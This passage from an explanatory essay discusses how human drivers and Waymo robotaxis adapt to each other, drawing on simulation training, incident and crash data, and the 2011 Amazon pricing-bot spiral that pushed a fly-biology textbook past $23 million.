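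The same post gives "negotiating passage in a narrow lane" as an example of a scene that takes longer to play out. Long scenes need more computing, and the quality of the simulation is harder to maintain. Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can now handle them. The scene on the Austin street was of this kind, but the post came out eight months earlier and doesn't cover how much practice the cars get in narrow streets.

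Waymo reports training among simulated drivers that react, but it is unclear from these posts whether any simulated driver learns from earlier encounters. Outsiders also have limited ways to check the company's claims about realism. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that some experts are not convinced that AI-generated training data matches reality.

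### Incident and crash records

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If one ride in 10,000 included a standoff, there would be about 50 a week, and most would never appear in the news. Estimating the true rate would require records that don't depend on someone filming.

Austin keeps a public database of incidents involving autonomous vehicles. According to a press report quoted by Off the Kuff, robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents reported between July 2023 and June 2026. This is a share of reported incidents, not of trips, so it could rise simply because other kinds of incident became rarer. It also counts both cars that stopped when they should have moved and cars that failed to stop. In July 2026, federal regulators demanded explanations from several developers after seeing a pattern of problems around emergency scenes.

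California's annual disengagement reports cover far more driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in a year and includes incidents in which a safety driver took control. A standoff between two driverless cars would not appear among these incidents because neither car has a safety driver to take control.

Crash records are more reassuring. Gazeta News' *Polícia da Flórida recebe treinamento para lidar com carros sem motorista* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving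 on freeways* (2026).

These figures make it unlikely that Waymo's cars crash unusually often because other drivers react to them. They are much less informative about delays. The crowd robot in van der Heiden and colleagues' experiment almost never collided, but it slowed everyone around it. A robotaxi that did the same would also have very few crashes.

### How people adapt to driverless cars

Drivers form habits mostly in encounters that go smoothly, which incident databases don't record. A field study could measure how much time drivers leave when they pull out in front of another car at a junction. Suppose they leave five seconds in front of any car when robotaxis first arrive. If, a year later, they still leave five seconds in front of human drivers but only four in front of robotaxis, they have probably learned that robotaxis give way. The comparison with human-driven cars matters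 because heavier traffic could shorten both gaps.

The robotaxis also change during that year. The Wall Street Journal describes Waymo's cars as making more of the trade-offs that human drivers make. After the June recall, Waymo returned its fleet to the freeways in July 2026 with updated software. A driver who learned in spring that Waymos always wait could be wrong by autumn, so researchers would need to know which software version each car was running, as well as how often each driver had encountered a Waymo.

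Some organised adaptation to driverless cars is already visible. Gazeta News reports that police officers, firefighters and paramedics in Coral Gables, Florida, are learning how to communicate with, enter, disable and move the cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 40,000 emergency workers. In Culver City, California, where Waymos repeatedly got stuck turning right at one intersection, FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* advised drivers to watch for stationary cars in the turning lane.

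In each of these cases people learn to work around the cars' failures. A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo because it always brakes presents a more awkward problem for the developer, since she learned to do it from the car's good behaviour.

### The book priced at 23 million dollars

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers raised the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology, to more than \$23 million. The mechanism is much clearer than in the robotaxi cases because both sellers' pricing rules can be worked out from the posted prices. Michael Eisen, a biologist at UC Berkeley, followed the prices and reconstructed the rules in *Amazon's \$23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

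Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If $b_n$ is bordeebook's price after round $n$, then

$$b_{n+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b_n \approx 1.2684\, b_n.$$

Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%, and the price doubled roughly every three days. Eisen recorded a price of \$3,536,675.57 early on. Eight more rounds multiply that by about 6.70 to give \$23.7 million, which matches the peak of \$23,698,655.93 on April 18.

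Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price is fixed. Against a fixed price of \$100, profnath would charge \$99.83 and have the cheapest copy. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy after a sale, so it charged enough to cover that cost and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. But each program set its price based on the other's, and neither rule accounted for that. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made both prices rise without limit.

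Sellers commonly used pricing rules of this kind. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use outside software to keep their prices, for example, \$1 below their rivals'. Two sellers who both did this would drive the price down instead of up, until one reached a minimum.

Both programs followed fixed rules, with no training. They were reactive co-agents, like two IDM cars. The case therefore shows the feedback that can arise when each side takes the other's behaviour as given, rather than a policy that learned the wrong thing in a simulator. A pricing program trained against rivals that respond could in principle learn that a rival's price follows its own.

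The rules were also easy to exploit. Eisen and the people he talked to began thinking of ways to profit from being able to predict the sellers' prices to five significant digits. The spiral ended only when somebody noticed it. On April 19 profnath's price fell to \$106.23, and bordeebook followed at \$134.97, still 1.27 times as high. If both sellers had kept the same rules, the price would have passed its old peak again after 51 more rounds.
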